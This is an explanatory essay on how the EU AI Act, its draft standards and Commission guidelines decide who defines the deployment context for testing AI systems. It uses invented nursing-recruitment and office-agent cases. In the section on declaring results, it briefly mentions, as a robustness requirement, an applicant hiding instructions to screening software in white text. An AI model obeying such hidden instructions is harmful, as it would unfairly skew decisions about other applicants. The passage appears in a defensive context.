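# Who defines the deployment context that AI must be tested against

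## What it means to test an AI system for its deployment context

Testing an AI system means running it on chosen cases under chosen conditions and recording the output. The result holds for those cases and conditions, and for others that are similar enough. The *deployment context* is the set of conditions under which people use the system: the tasks, the users, the people affected by the outputs, the data and tools the system works with, its permissions and the human oversight around it. Regulators and standards bodies ask developers to test under conditions like these, which someone must first define.

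Software that detects pneumonia in medical images shows why tests should match the deployment context. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites a 2018 study that found the accuracy of such models varied from hospital to hospital, with evidence that the models could exploit clues specific to one hospital. A developer who randomly splits one hospital's images into training and test sets may never notice, because both sets contain the same clues. The paper calls the missing property external validity, which a test has when its evidence extends to the people, circumstances, time periods and workflows in which the system will operate.

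Whoever describes the deployment conditions largely decides what a test can show, before anyone has picked a metric. If the description reads "adult patients at this hospital", a test can be entirely sound and still provide no evidence about children at another hospital. Recent work on method recommends that evaluators put the description in writing. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which starts from automated driving, proposes an "evaluation contract" that defines the mix of situations in deployment and the scope of the claim. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for each study to name the population, task, organisational setting and version of the AI for which its findings should hold. This is good advice for someone running a study, but in commerce the tester, the seller and the customer are often different organisations,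 and one of them has to write the description.

Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the provider, meaning the company that supplies the system under its own name, defines the deployment context. Under the voluntary framework of NIST, the US standards agency, each organisation describes its own context. When a product has open-ended uses, often nobody describes the context in full.

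### The parties

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's official glossary, defines "provider" broadly. A provider develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, for money or free. The term therefore covers both the *model developer*, which trains the underlying model, and the *system provider*, which turns a model into a product. One firm can be both, as when a company trains a model and sells its own chat assistant built on it.

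A *deployer* is a person or organisation, such as a hospital or an employer, that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes such as planning a holiday. An employer that builds a tool under its own name for its own staff is both a provider and a deployer, because the Act counts supply "for own use" as putting a system into service.

The *user* is the person operating the system, usually an employee of the deployer. The *affected person* is someone the system's output affects, such as a patient, loan applicant or job candidate. Article 3 defines neither, although the Act includes affected persons in its scope. The European Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined affected persons as any person or group "subject to or otherwise affected by an AI system", but the final list of definitions omits this. The legal definition of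 what a system is for depends only on what the provider intends and states, so neither affected people nor the deployer have a part in it.

### Models, systems and agents

People use "model" and "system" loosely, and so do many official documents. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents as well as the academic literature, and found the boundary between the two ambiguous and inconsistent. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture that uses them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects them. A company's standing instructions for its chatbot are part of the system, as is any database the chatbot consults.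 The AI Act makes a similar distinction. Its recital 97, which the European Commission quotes in its answers to common questions, describes models as essential components that "do not constitute AI systems on their own".

Sun and colleagues discuss a case in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model, because components they had added at the system level led it to produce the material. A test of the model without those components might well have found nothing wrong.

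A *general-purpose AI model* can perform many distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. A *general-purpose AI system* is a product based on such a model that can itself serve many purposes. An *AI agent* plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using outside tools, with limited human involvement. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In the European Commission's view, an agent is typically a system that contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for systems and for models both apply. Agents matter to testers because they can act on their mistakes. A chat assistant that confuses two dates writes a wrong sentence, which the user may catch, but an agent with access to the calendar moves the meeting. Much of what could go wrong with an agent depends on its tools and permissions, so a description of its context is incomplete without them.

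### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether it works for its use. NIST takes its definition of validation from the quality-management standard ISO 9000, which requires evidence that the system meets the needs of a "specific intended use or application". Validation therefore requires someone to name the use first, while verification requires only the specification.

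Mukundan and colleagues describe a hiring system that predicts how long employees will stay in a job. Suppose that the system reaches the accuracy its specification demands. An employer then reads a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. But people also leave jobs because of bad working conditions or better offers, so an accurate forecast of retention does not measure diligence. The system has passed verification, but nobody has validated it for the employer's use.

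In machine learning, "validation data" usually means data that developers use to tune a system while they are building it, and the European Commission's text of Article 3 uses the term the same way. A company can therefore hold a large validation data set without having validated its product for any use in NIST's sense. The Act defines "testing data" as data for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before it goes on sale. It defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". The provider states that purpose, so a system can perform well by the legal definition and still do badly at the job its customers give it. The terms are also unsettled in the United States, where a NIST draft on AI testing invited comments on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

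### Stating what a product is for

The idea of *intended purpose* predates AI regulation. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains that it comes from EU product safety law. A manufacturer states what its product is for, and the authorities hold it to that statement. The AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as set out in the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. Because sales materials count, the authorities can hold a company to the uses it advertises even if its manual describes narrower ones.

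The arrangement suits a medical device such as software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. Its manufacturer can state the disease, the kind of photograph, the patients and who will read the result. The test follows almost directly from that statement. Testers collect such photographs from such patients, have eye specialists grade them, and compare the software's answers with the specialists' grades. Mukundan and colleagues choose this example because the disease has a clinical definition and leaves visible signs. In a 2016 study on existing images, such software had high sensitivity (it caught most diseased cases) and high specificity (it cleared most healthy ones).

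They also treat that evidence as support only for detecting the disease in photographs. Deciding whom to refer for treatment at a particular clinic is a different use, with its own patients, image quality and gaps in the medical history, so it needs separate validation. A manufacturer that wants to sell the software for referrals has to state that use and show that the software works for it. The main attraction of the product-safety approach is that manufacturers must provide evidence for each additional claim they make about a product.

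The AI Act does not give the provider complete control over how the deployment context is defined. It also recognises *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that one can expect from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. But the provider still states the intended purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, explains in its recitals what counts as a safety function by reference to a system's intended purpose "as determined by the provider".

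Other rule-makers start from the organisation instead of the product. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's research service, notes that existing international standards for AI tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses it. Standards for the AI Act have to address instead the risks that a product poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

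The product-safety idea is harder to apply to a product with no single purpose, partly because the statement of its purpose becomes very vague. "An assistant for everyday work" accurately describes many AI products, but no one could derive a test plan from it.

The less obvious difficulty, which even a well-intentioned provider would face, is that open-ended conversation with a language model has no ready population to sample from, whereas a tester of the eye software can sample real photographs. Mukundan and colleagues point out that writing down a probability distribution over everything users might type is no evidence that future users will follow it. What a person types next may depend on what they want, the model's last reply, the screen layout and the work they are doing. Without a justified account of that process, an average score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions,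 doesn't guarantee how the model will perform in use. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a defensible distribution may be possible for a bounded workflow. For other uses, they propose that testers work through plausible scenarios and make narrower claims.

Their objection applies most strongly to averages. If an agent forwards a confidential file to a stranger during a test, the tester knows that the agent can do this, whatever the distribution of future requests. But without knowing that distribution, the tester can't say how often it will happen.

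### An office agent that ranks job applicants

In an invented case that combines these difficulties, a software company sells an AI agent that handles email, documents and calendars, built on another developer's general-purpose model. In its manual and sales pages, the company describes office work, but neither offers the agent for hiring nor rules that use out. An employer buys the agent for its staff. A recruiter there has 200 applications for one post, so she gives the agent the folder of CVs and the job advertisement, and asks it to rank the applicants and draft invitations to the top ten. She reads only those ten CVs.

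The software company is the system provider, and the maker of the model is the model developer. The employer is the deployer, the recruiter is the user, and the 200 applicants are the affected people.

This scenario is plausible. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly mention human resources and recruitment in their marketing. CEE Legal Matters considers an employee who starts screening CVs with Microsoft's Copilot, a similar assistant, without management realising it.

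Before release, the provider may have tested whether the agent finds the right email, summarises a document faithfully and books meetings that do not clash. The agent could pass all of those tests and still rank applicants lower if they took time out to raise children. Checking the ranking alone would not be enough either. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) work through a similar case in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, where a rail operator wants to use a ranking tool in hiring. They note that such a tool influences reviewers partly through which applications they see first, and that reviewers short of time may default to the names at the top. Tests of the model do not measure this effect, so someone has to observe recruiters at work.

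The legal requirements also change with the task. In worked examples from recruitment, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system intended for ranking candidates as high-risk, the class that carries the Act's main testing duties. They exempt systems intended for scheduling interviews or acknowledging applications by email, because these are narrow procedural tasks. The office agent can do all three in one afternoon with the same model and permissions, depending on what the recruiter requests.

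Who should have described hiring as part of this agent's deployment context and tested the agent for it? The model developer knows the model but has not seen the office product or the employer. The provider knows the product and sold it for other work, though it could probably have guessed that someone would try using it for hiring. Of the three, only the employer knows that the agent is being used for hiring, but Holmes and colleagues point out that many organisations that adopt AI have no dedicated capacity to evaluate it. The applicants may not know that an agent ranked them.

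## How the EU AI Act and its standards turn a stated purpose into a test

The AI Act's testing rules are easiest to follow for a high-risk system with one clear purpose. A hypothetical example is a company that sells software for ranking applicants for nursing posts in German hospitals. The software reads CVs in German, and a recruiter reads every CV before choosing whom to interview. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III. The duties for systems on the list start on 2 December 2027. From then, the company, as the provider, will have to derive risks and tests from its own description of the product, declare the results in the manual and keep collecting evidence after the sale.

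### From purpose to risk

The company first writes down the system's intended purpose, including the type of post, the country, the language and the recruiter's part in the decision. Every later step refers to this statement. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the risk-management rule, requires the company to start by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. For example, the software might rank nurses with foreign diplomas too low because it was trained on data from hospitals that seldom hired them.

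Next, the provider must estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a hospital might use the software to rank porters, or a recruiter in a hurry might open only the first ten CVs. Once the product is on sale, the provider also evaluates risks that appear in its monitoring data.

Article 9(3) limits the risk analysis to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a hospital gives one recruiter 600 applications a day, the provider can warn against it and design the screen to discourage skimming, but it can't hire a second recruiter. The limit is fair to providers, but it also lets them argue for leaving awkward parts of the deployment context out of the analysis because only the customer can change them.

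The provider then chooses measures against the risks. It has to remove or reduce them by design as far as technically feasible, control those it can't remove, and inform or train deployers about the rest. When choosing, it must consider how much the deployer is likely to know and the "presumable context" of use. The provider has to presume the context because it doesn't work where the system is used, such as in a hospital. Article 9 doesn't require it to watch a recruiter at work or talk to an applicant first, but it must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

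The Article requires the remaining risk to be judged acceptable but does not specify who makes that judgement. In practice the provider does, at least at first.

### Metrics and thresholds

Under Article 9, testing helps the provider find the right measures against risk, and it must show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements. The provider can test at any point in development but must do so before the product goes on sale. Before testing, the provider must set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

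The Act doesn't define "probabilistic threshold". A natural reading is a minimum success rate, perhaps with a required level of confidence. Fixing the threshold in advance stops a provider from looking at the score and then choosing a pass mark just below it. But the Act sets no pass marks itself, so the provider chooses what to measure and what score is needed to pass.

An invented example shows how much depends on those choices. The company gathers past applications, and experienced recruiters pick 400 applicants they would interview. The metric is the share of these 400 that the software places in the top half of its ranking, and the threshold is 90%. The software places 368 there, or 92%, so it passes.

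Suppose the company had instead written "at least 90%, with 95% confidence". With 400 cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400), or 89.3% to 94.7%. The lower end is below 90%, so the software would fail on the same data.

Now suppose that 40 of the 400 applicants had returned to nursing after a career break. The software places only 26 of these 40 in the top half (65%), compared with 342 of the other 360 (95%), so the total is still 368. A provider that wrote "applicants for nursing posts" in its description and tested only the average would miss this gap, while a provider that had named returning nurses as a group would have to explain it.

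Article 9 includes foreseeable misuse in the risk analysis, but its sentences on testing mention only the intended purpose. The company must therefore evaluate the risk that recruiters read only the first ten CVs, but Article 9 doesn't expressly require a test in which they do. That duty arguably follows indirectly, since testing has to identify the right measures against risk and some of those risks come from misuse, but the rule would be stronger if the drafters had written it down.

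### Data from the right setting

A large test set can still fail to represent the setting where a system will be used. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires data for training, tuning and testing to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" in view of the intended purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A combination of data sets can meet these conditions even if no single one does.

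Article 10(4) comes closest to a legal requirement for a representative test. The data have to take account of what is particular to the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use. The Act leaves those four adjectives undefined, but they are easy to apply to the nursing software:

- The geographical setting is Germany, with its own nursing diplomas and its own rules for recognising foreign ones.
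- The context is a hospital, so applications to care homes may be a poor substitute.
- Behaviour includes how nurses write their CVs, and whether many now use a chatbot to do it.
- The functional setting includes the hospital's application portal, which may deliver badly scanned pages.

The data duty in Article 10 applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", so a vague purpose can weaken it. If a provider says only that its system "ranks job applicants", without naming a country, profession or kind of employer, the provider could defend almost any collection of CVs as representative. An authority might answer that such a broad purpose requires very broad data. Article 10 supports either argument, so authorities have good reason to insist on precise descriptions.

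Providers also have to record their assumptions about what the data measure and identify gaps in the data. For example, a company that uses length of stay as its measure of a good nurse must state that assumption in writing, where others can challenge it.

Checking results by group is difficult because few CVs mention ethnicity or disability. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the AI Act, moved the permission to use such sensitive data into a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally use the data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. The Article extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other systems, but does not oblige them to look for bias.

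### Declaring the results

The provider reports its results to customers in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these instructions to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires them to state the intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider tested and that deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. They must also describe the human oversight measures and any circumstances of intended use or foreseeable misuse that may create risks.

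The most useful item for the hospital may be performance for specific groups, but the provider has to include this only "when appropriate". In the invented test above, a manual could state the 92% and leave out the 65% unless someone established that the breakdown was appropriate, though with a gap that large it would be hard to argue that it wasn't.

Article 15 also requires resilience to errors in the environment where the system operates, particularly errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. For example, the software might read a two-column CV in the wrong order. The system must also resist deliberate manipulation, such as an applicant hiding instructions to the software in white text. The Commission has to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so providers may eventually have tests that they did not design themselves.

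A provider that dislikes a test result can improve the product or narrow its intended purpose, and narrowing is often the right response. If the eye software from the previous section fails on blurred photographs, its manufacturer can require sharp ones and have the software reject the rest. Excluding applicants with career breaks from the nursing software's purpose would make little sense, because a hospital can't run a separate recruitment procedure for them. The rule on risk measures also counts against this exclusion, because it puts design before warnings. Because sales materials form part of the intended purpose, the company could not exclude returning nurses in the manual while advertising the product for all nursing applicants.

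### When the provider assesses itself

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, the procedure for demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the procedure depends on the kind of system. For systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include recruitment, education and access to essential services, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

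This self-assessment is called internal control, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* reproduces the procedure. The provider checks its own quality-management system, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. No outside body takes part, so the company that described the hospital, chose the 90% threshold and collected the CVs also decides whether they were good enough.

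For biometric systems, in point 1, however, the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or, where these exist, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The arrival of the standards will therefore reduce outside checking of biometric systems, because companies that fully apply them will be able to choose internal control instead.

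AI products already covered by safety laws are assessed under those laws. The eye software would be a medical device, so its manufacturer would normally need a notified body to assess it. Under Article 43, as amended in July 2026, that assessment must also cover the AI requirements, and parts of the Act's procedure for notified bodies apply. Those parts give the body access to the data sets and let it demand further evidence or tests. If the manufacturer's tests do not satisfy the body, it must run its own. So before any clinic buys the product, someone outside the manufacturer can question whether the test photographs resemble those in ordinary clinics, but nobody has that role for the nursing software.

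The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. The European Commission's glossary defines this to include an unplanned change that alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. If the company starts selling its software to care homes, it must repeat the assessment.

### Testing with real users

Article 9 allows but does not require a provider to test in real-world conditions. The European Commission's glossary defines such testing as temporary and "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". The company could, for example, have three hospitals use the software on real applications for two months. It would then learn how often recruiters stop reading early, which it cannot learn from old CVs.

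The Act does not cover research, testing or development done before a system goes on sale, except for testing in real-world conditions, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The provider must still show later that it did the laboratory tests, but no authority supervises them at the time.

For real-world tests outside a regulator's own test programme, the provider must write a plan that covers the aims, method, places, population, duration and monitoring. Such a plan nearly describes the deployment context. For systems on the Annex III list, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, the provider must submit the plan to the *market surveillance authority*, the national body that polices products on sale, and get its approval. If the authority doesn't respond within thirty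 days, approval is assumed unless national law requires an explicit decision. The provider must also register the test in a part of the EU database that the public can't read.

An official who receives the plan could object that three university hospitals in large cities don't represent German hospitals. This is one of the few points before the sale when anyone outside the company can raise such an objection. But a busy authority may let the thirty days pass without responding, and a provider can avoid the discussion by testing only in the laboratory.

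The people a provider tests a system on generally also have to consent freely, after learning what the test involves. A nurse applying for a job may not feel free to refuse. If many applicants do refuse, those who remain may differ from the usual applicants, which would make the test less representative in a way the provider can't easily correct.

The July 2026 amendment opened real-world testing to more providers. Under the new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, providers of products governed by a group of EU safety laws, including those on medical devices, can use the procedure, as can providers of systems on the Annex III list. They can run the test alone or with future deployers. The European Union also added Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world testing for another group of products, including aircraft and now machinery. A state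 that allows it must require the provider and the authority to agree on a plan.

### After the sale

Customers will use the product in some ways the provider did not expect. Article 72 therefore requires the provider to run a monitoring system that collects and analyses data on the product's performance throughout its life, some of which may come from deployers. If hospitals report that the software ranks experienced foreign nurses below new graduates, the provider has to evaluate this as a new risk and, where necessary, correct the product.

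Monitoring can correct a poor description of the deployment context, but only if someone collects the right information. The hospital knows whom it invites to interview but rarely learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, and the software company learns even less.

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The European Union dropped this requirement in 2026 to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. This sensibly lets providers adapt their plans to their products, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans in different formats.

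### The new dates

The European Union postponed the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under existing safety laws. It blamed delays in the standards and guidance, and in appointing national authorities.

If the company sells its nursing software before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change the design afterwards, the high-risk rules don't apply to it. The recitals extend this exemption to later copies of the same type and model, as long as at least one was lawfully sold before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore buy software in 2029 whose provider never had to run the tests described above.

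### The draft standard for risk management

The Act leaves the details of how to write a test plan to *harmonised standards*, which two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's FAQ on these standards, once the Official Journal of the EU has cited a standard, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The authorities then have to prove that the product does not comply.

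The standard for Article 9 is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), known by its draft number prEN 18228. It went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The public sample contains the table of contents, introduction, scope and part of the definitions. The detailed requirements are in the paid version.

The standard's public text addresses providers and takes a product-safety approach. It explicitly excludes managing the risks that organisations themselves face. Its scope requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This is understandable, because no single level would suit toys, loan decisions and nursing applications. Still, a provider can follow the standard fully and accept a level of risk that another provider, or a nurse, would reject. Article 9 leaves open who evaluates whether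 the remaining risk is acceptable, and the standard's introduction assigns this to the provider.

The definitions contain some useful additions to the Act:

- A note on misuse includes the behaviour of all relevant types of user, and both deliberate and accidental misuse.
- A note on performance explains that the provider evaluates it in the context of use, and that the conditions of the evaluation can affect the result significantly.
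- The draft describes real-world testing as testing in the "intended context of use or deployment environment".
- A note to that definition counts, as part of checking conformity, whether the overall remaining risk is acceptable under both intended purpose and foreseeable misuse.

Article 9's sentences on testing omit misuse, and the last note partly fills that gap. A provider that followed the note would have reason to include in its tests the recruiter who reads only ten CVs. But such notes explain a definition and usually do not create a requirement, so whether a provider must test for misuse depends largely on the clauses themselves.

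The contents list gives only an outline of those clauses. Risk identification covers intended purpose first, then reasonably foreseeable misuse, then the system's characteristics and hazards. Testing comes later, with separate clauses on the test plan, real-world testing, and monitoring and reporting. This order suggests that providers should derive their tests from the purpose and the risks rather than start with an available benchmark. The definitions partly support this reading, because they make the test plan a written document with stated objectives and place it in the risk management file. The clause on intended purpose is about a page long, and its title does not show whether a provider must consult deployers or affected people before writing the statement of purpose. This is probably the most important thing to check in the final text.

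### The other standards

CEN and CENELEC divided the rest of the work among several standards. The letters "pr" mark a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Part of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | Article 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Articles 12 to 14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 |
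| EN 18286 | Quality management | Article 17 |

For the nursing software, prEN 18284 covers whether the company's collection of CVs is good enough, and prEN 18229-2 covers how the company measures and states the 92%. EN 18286 covers the company's procedures, including those for testing and for monitoring after the sale. None of these standards provides a way to determine from the software alone that German hospitals are the right setting, so the company has to specify the setting itself. If it gets the setting wrong, the error will carry over into the data set, the metric and the declared accuracy, even if the company follows every procedure.

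International standards help somewhat with the description. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Its goals and definitions differ from the Act's, so the European Commission does not consider it a substitute for the Act's quality-management requirement and asked for a separate European standard. A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 without showing that the nursing software works in a hospital.

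ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals and society. It is more directly relevant because organisations that follow it document intended and unintended uses, the place and language of deployment, and the people affected. A provider could use those headings to write a much better statement of intended purpose than it would from the Act's definition alone. The 42119 series covers testing. Its second part applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software-testing standards to AI, and prEN 18228 takes most of its testing vocabulary from the same family. All of these are voluntary, and following them gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

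The European standards are late. The European Commission originally asked for them by April 2025, but the draft on risk management reached the comment stage more than a year after that. In May 2026 the Commission still expected the first standards to be published that year. It reviews a standard only after publication and then decides whether to have it cited in the Official Journal, so at that point none of them gave providers the presumption of conformity. A company can already use a draft to prepare, but the final text may differ.

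### Who can dispute the description

The provider alone writes the description of the nursing software's deployment context, and no one has to approve it before the sale. An authority can comment if the provider chooses real-world testing or joins a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which a company develops and tests a system under a regulator's supervision. In a sandbox, the company and the authority agree on a plan that sets the conditions of the work. The European Union requires member states to have at least one sandbox running by August 2027, but joining is voluntary.

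Outsiders can learn more once the product is on sale. Providers must register most systems on the Annex III list in a public EU database, with a description of the intended purpose and the instructions for use. A nurses' union could read there that the company tested its software on applications to university hospitals. The union could not read the risk file or the test plan, because the company gives those to the authorities on request, not to the public.

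Under Article 85 of the original EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority can examine the documentation, evaluate a system that presents a risk, and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. If one company makes both the product and the general-purpose model inside it, the Commission's AI Office usually takes the authority's place and can also act on complaints.

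National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have a stronger position than the union. Since the EU revised their powers in 2026, they request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents don't settle whether someone has infringed fundamental rights, such a body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. That test doesn't have to use the provider's CVs or its threshold. An equality body that doubted the 65% figure could ask for a test on nurses returning from career breaks.

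This is the strongest challenge to the provider's description in the chain, but it depends on someone first noticing a problem. The rejected nurse sees only one rejection, though the hospital may see a pattern after a few hundred, if it looks. Even then, the authority has to show that the provider broke a rule, for instance by overlooking a misuse it should have foreseen or using data that did not fit its stated purpose. It can't simply replace the provider's description of the hospital with a better one. A vague description gives the authority less to check and leaves more open to dispute than a precise one.

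## How EU law treats AI systems offered for almost any use

The company that sells the nursing software knows what the software is for, so it can work through the AI Act's requirements in order. This is harder for the company that sells the office agent. Its manual covers email, documents and calendars, but the employer's recruiter uses the agent to rank 200 applicants. If the agent's intended purpose includes ranking applicants, the agent is a high-risk system and the company must test it for recruitment before the sale. If the intended purpose includes no high-risk use, the Act's main testing duties don't apply. The company then doesn't even have to analyse the risk that someone will use the agent for hiring, because only providers of high-risk systems have to consider foreseeable misuse.

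The stated purpose therefore determines whether the provider must test and what it must test for. A product described as "an assistant for everyday work" arguably has either no high-risk purpose, because its provider names none, or all of them, because everyday work includes hiring, lending and grading exams.

Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, attribute the difficulty to timing. The Commission set out its approach in a White Paper in February 2020 and proposed the Act in April 2021. GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, came out between those dates. Boine and Rolnick argue that policymakers at the time thought of AI mainly as statistical software with one job, such as COMPAS, which scored American defendants' risk of reoffending. By their account, policymakers recognised the gap after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and added rules late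 to a text built around end uses.

The Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, considered two ways to close the gap. Its negotiating text of December 2022 contained a special rule for general-purpose systems, which Muller quotes in a submission to the German parliament. For certain requirements, the rule replaced "intended purpose" with "possible use". In 2023 the Council's presidency proposed a milder rule for systems that deployers could use directly in at least one high-risk scenario. It would have required providers to list in the instructions the high-risk uses for which the system may be used. Neither rule is in the final Act, which defines purpose by what the provider intends and has no special definition for providers that intend no particular use.

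### The Commission's draft rule

On 19 May 2026, the European Commission proposed an approach to AI systems offered for almost any use. It appears in paragraphs 10 to 14 of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification.

Under paragraph 10, the intended purpose matters both for classifying a system and for assessing whether a high-risk system meets the requirements. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe the envisaged use and the system's functions unambiguously. A provider that intends its system for several contexts should describe them, so that others can see whether any is high-risk.

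Paragraph 12 deals with providers that give only a general description. Its test has roughly five steps:

1. Collect what the provider has written about the system, including the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, marketing and technical documentation. The Act's own definition does not list contracts, terms or usage policies, so the draft makes explicit that these count too.
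2. Check whether this material presents the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions".
3. Check whether it consistently limits the system's application or excludes high-risk uses.
4. If the presentation is broad and has no such limits, treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk. This applies "in particular" where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.
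5. Disregard a bare exclusion, for example in the terms of service, if the provider's examples or marketing in effect promote the excluded use.

Under paragraph 13, the provider makes this assessment itself, and the market surveillance authorities supervise it. According to paragraph 14, deployers and others can take on a provider's duties, for instance by changing a system's purpose.

The fourth step, which could be called the deemed high-risk rule, is a somewhat awkward reading of the Act. The Act uses foreseeability to define misuse, and paragraph 10 places misuse outside the intended purpose. Paragraph 12 then uses foreseeability to help decide which uses fall within the intended purpose. The two paragraphs are consistent only if a foreseeable use counts as intended or as misuse depending on how broadly the provider presents the system, which seems to be the idea. Using a system for hiring,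 for example, would hardly be misuse if the provider sold it for every purpose.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are also unfinished. The Commission extended its consultation by a month, and Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives the new deadline as 23 July 2026. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists two further steps before adoption: consultation with the AI Board, which represents the member states, and another round of public comment. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December, and it has not published a revised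 paragraph 12, so the May wording is still the one to work from.

### Three versions of the office agent

If the company advertises an agent that "takes care of the paperwork in every department" and never mentions recruitment, the purpose still includes high-risk uses under paragraph 12, because the description is broad and nothing limits it. Recruitment is also easy to foresee as a use of a product that reads documents and sends invitations. Smith (2026) remarked two days after publication, in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, that the paragraph changes what some had assumed about general-purpose assistants.

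The agent can be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. According to Freshfields, the draft treats human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, which doesn't take a system out of that class. The company also can't avoid the class by dividing the agent into a CV reader, a scorer and a mailer and calling each one a minor tool. The draft requires an assessment of the combined system where joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, including when agents coordinate their actions. Only parts that are genuinely separable and purely procedural or preparatory can stay outside the high-risk class.

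The company's best defence is that office work is a limited purpose. Paragraph 12 doesn't specify how broad a description must be before it counts as general. An authority could easily argue that "every department" is general, but a manual that describes only email, documents and calendars would be much harder to classify.

A company's terms of service might forbid using its agent for recruitment while its website quotes a satisfied HR manager and offers a ready-made prompt for comparing CVs. Under the draft, the agent is still high-risk because the company's own examples promote the excluded use. An authority could prove that promotion with a few screenshots of the website.

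A less blatant case is harder to classify, such as one where the terms forbid recruitment and the marketing is broad but never mentions HR. Nothing promotes the excluded use, so the sentence about bare exclusions doesn't quite apply. But under paragraph 12, limits should also be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials", and a clause that appears only in the terms doesn't meet that standard. The agent is probably still high-risk, but the final guidelines could usefully include this example because it describes a lot of ordinary software.

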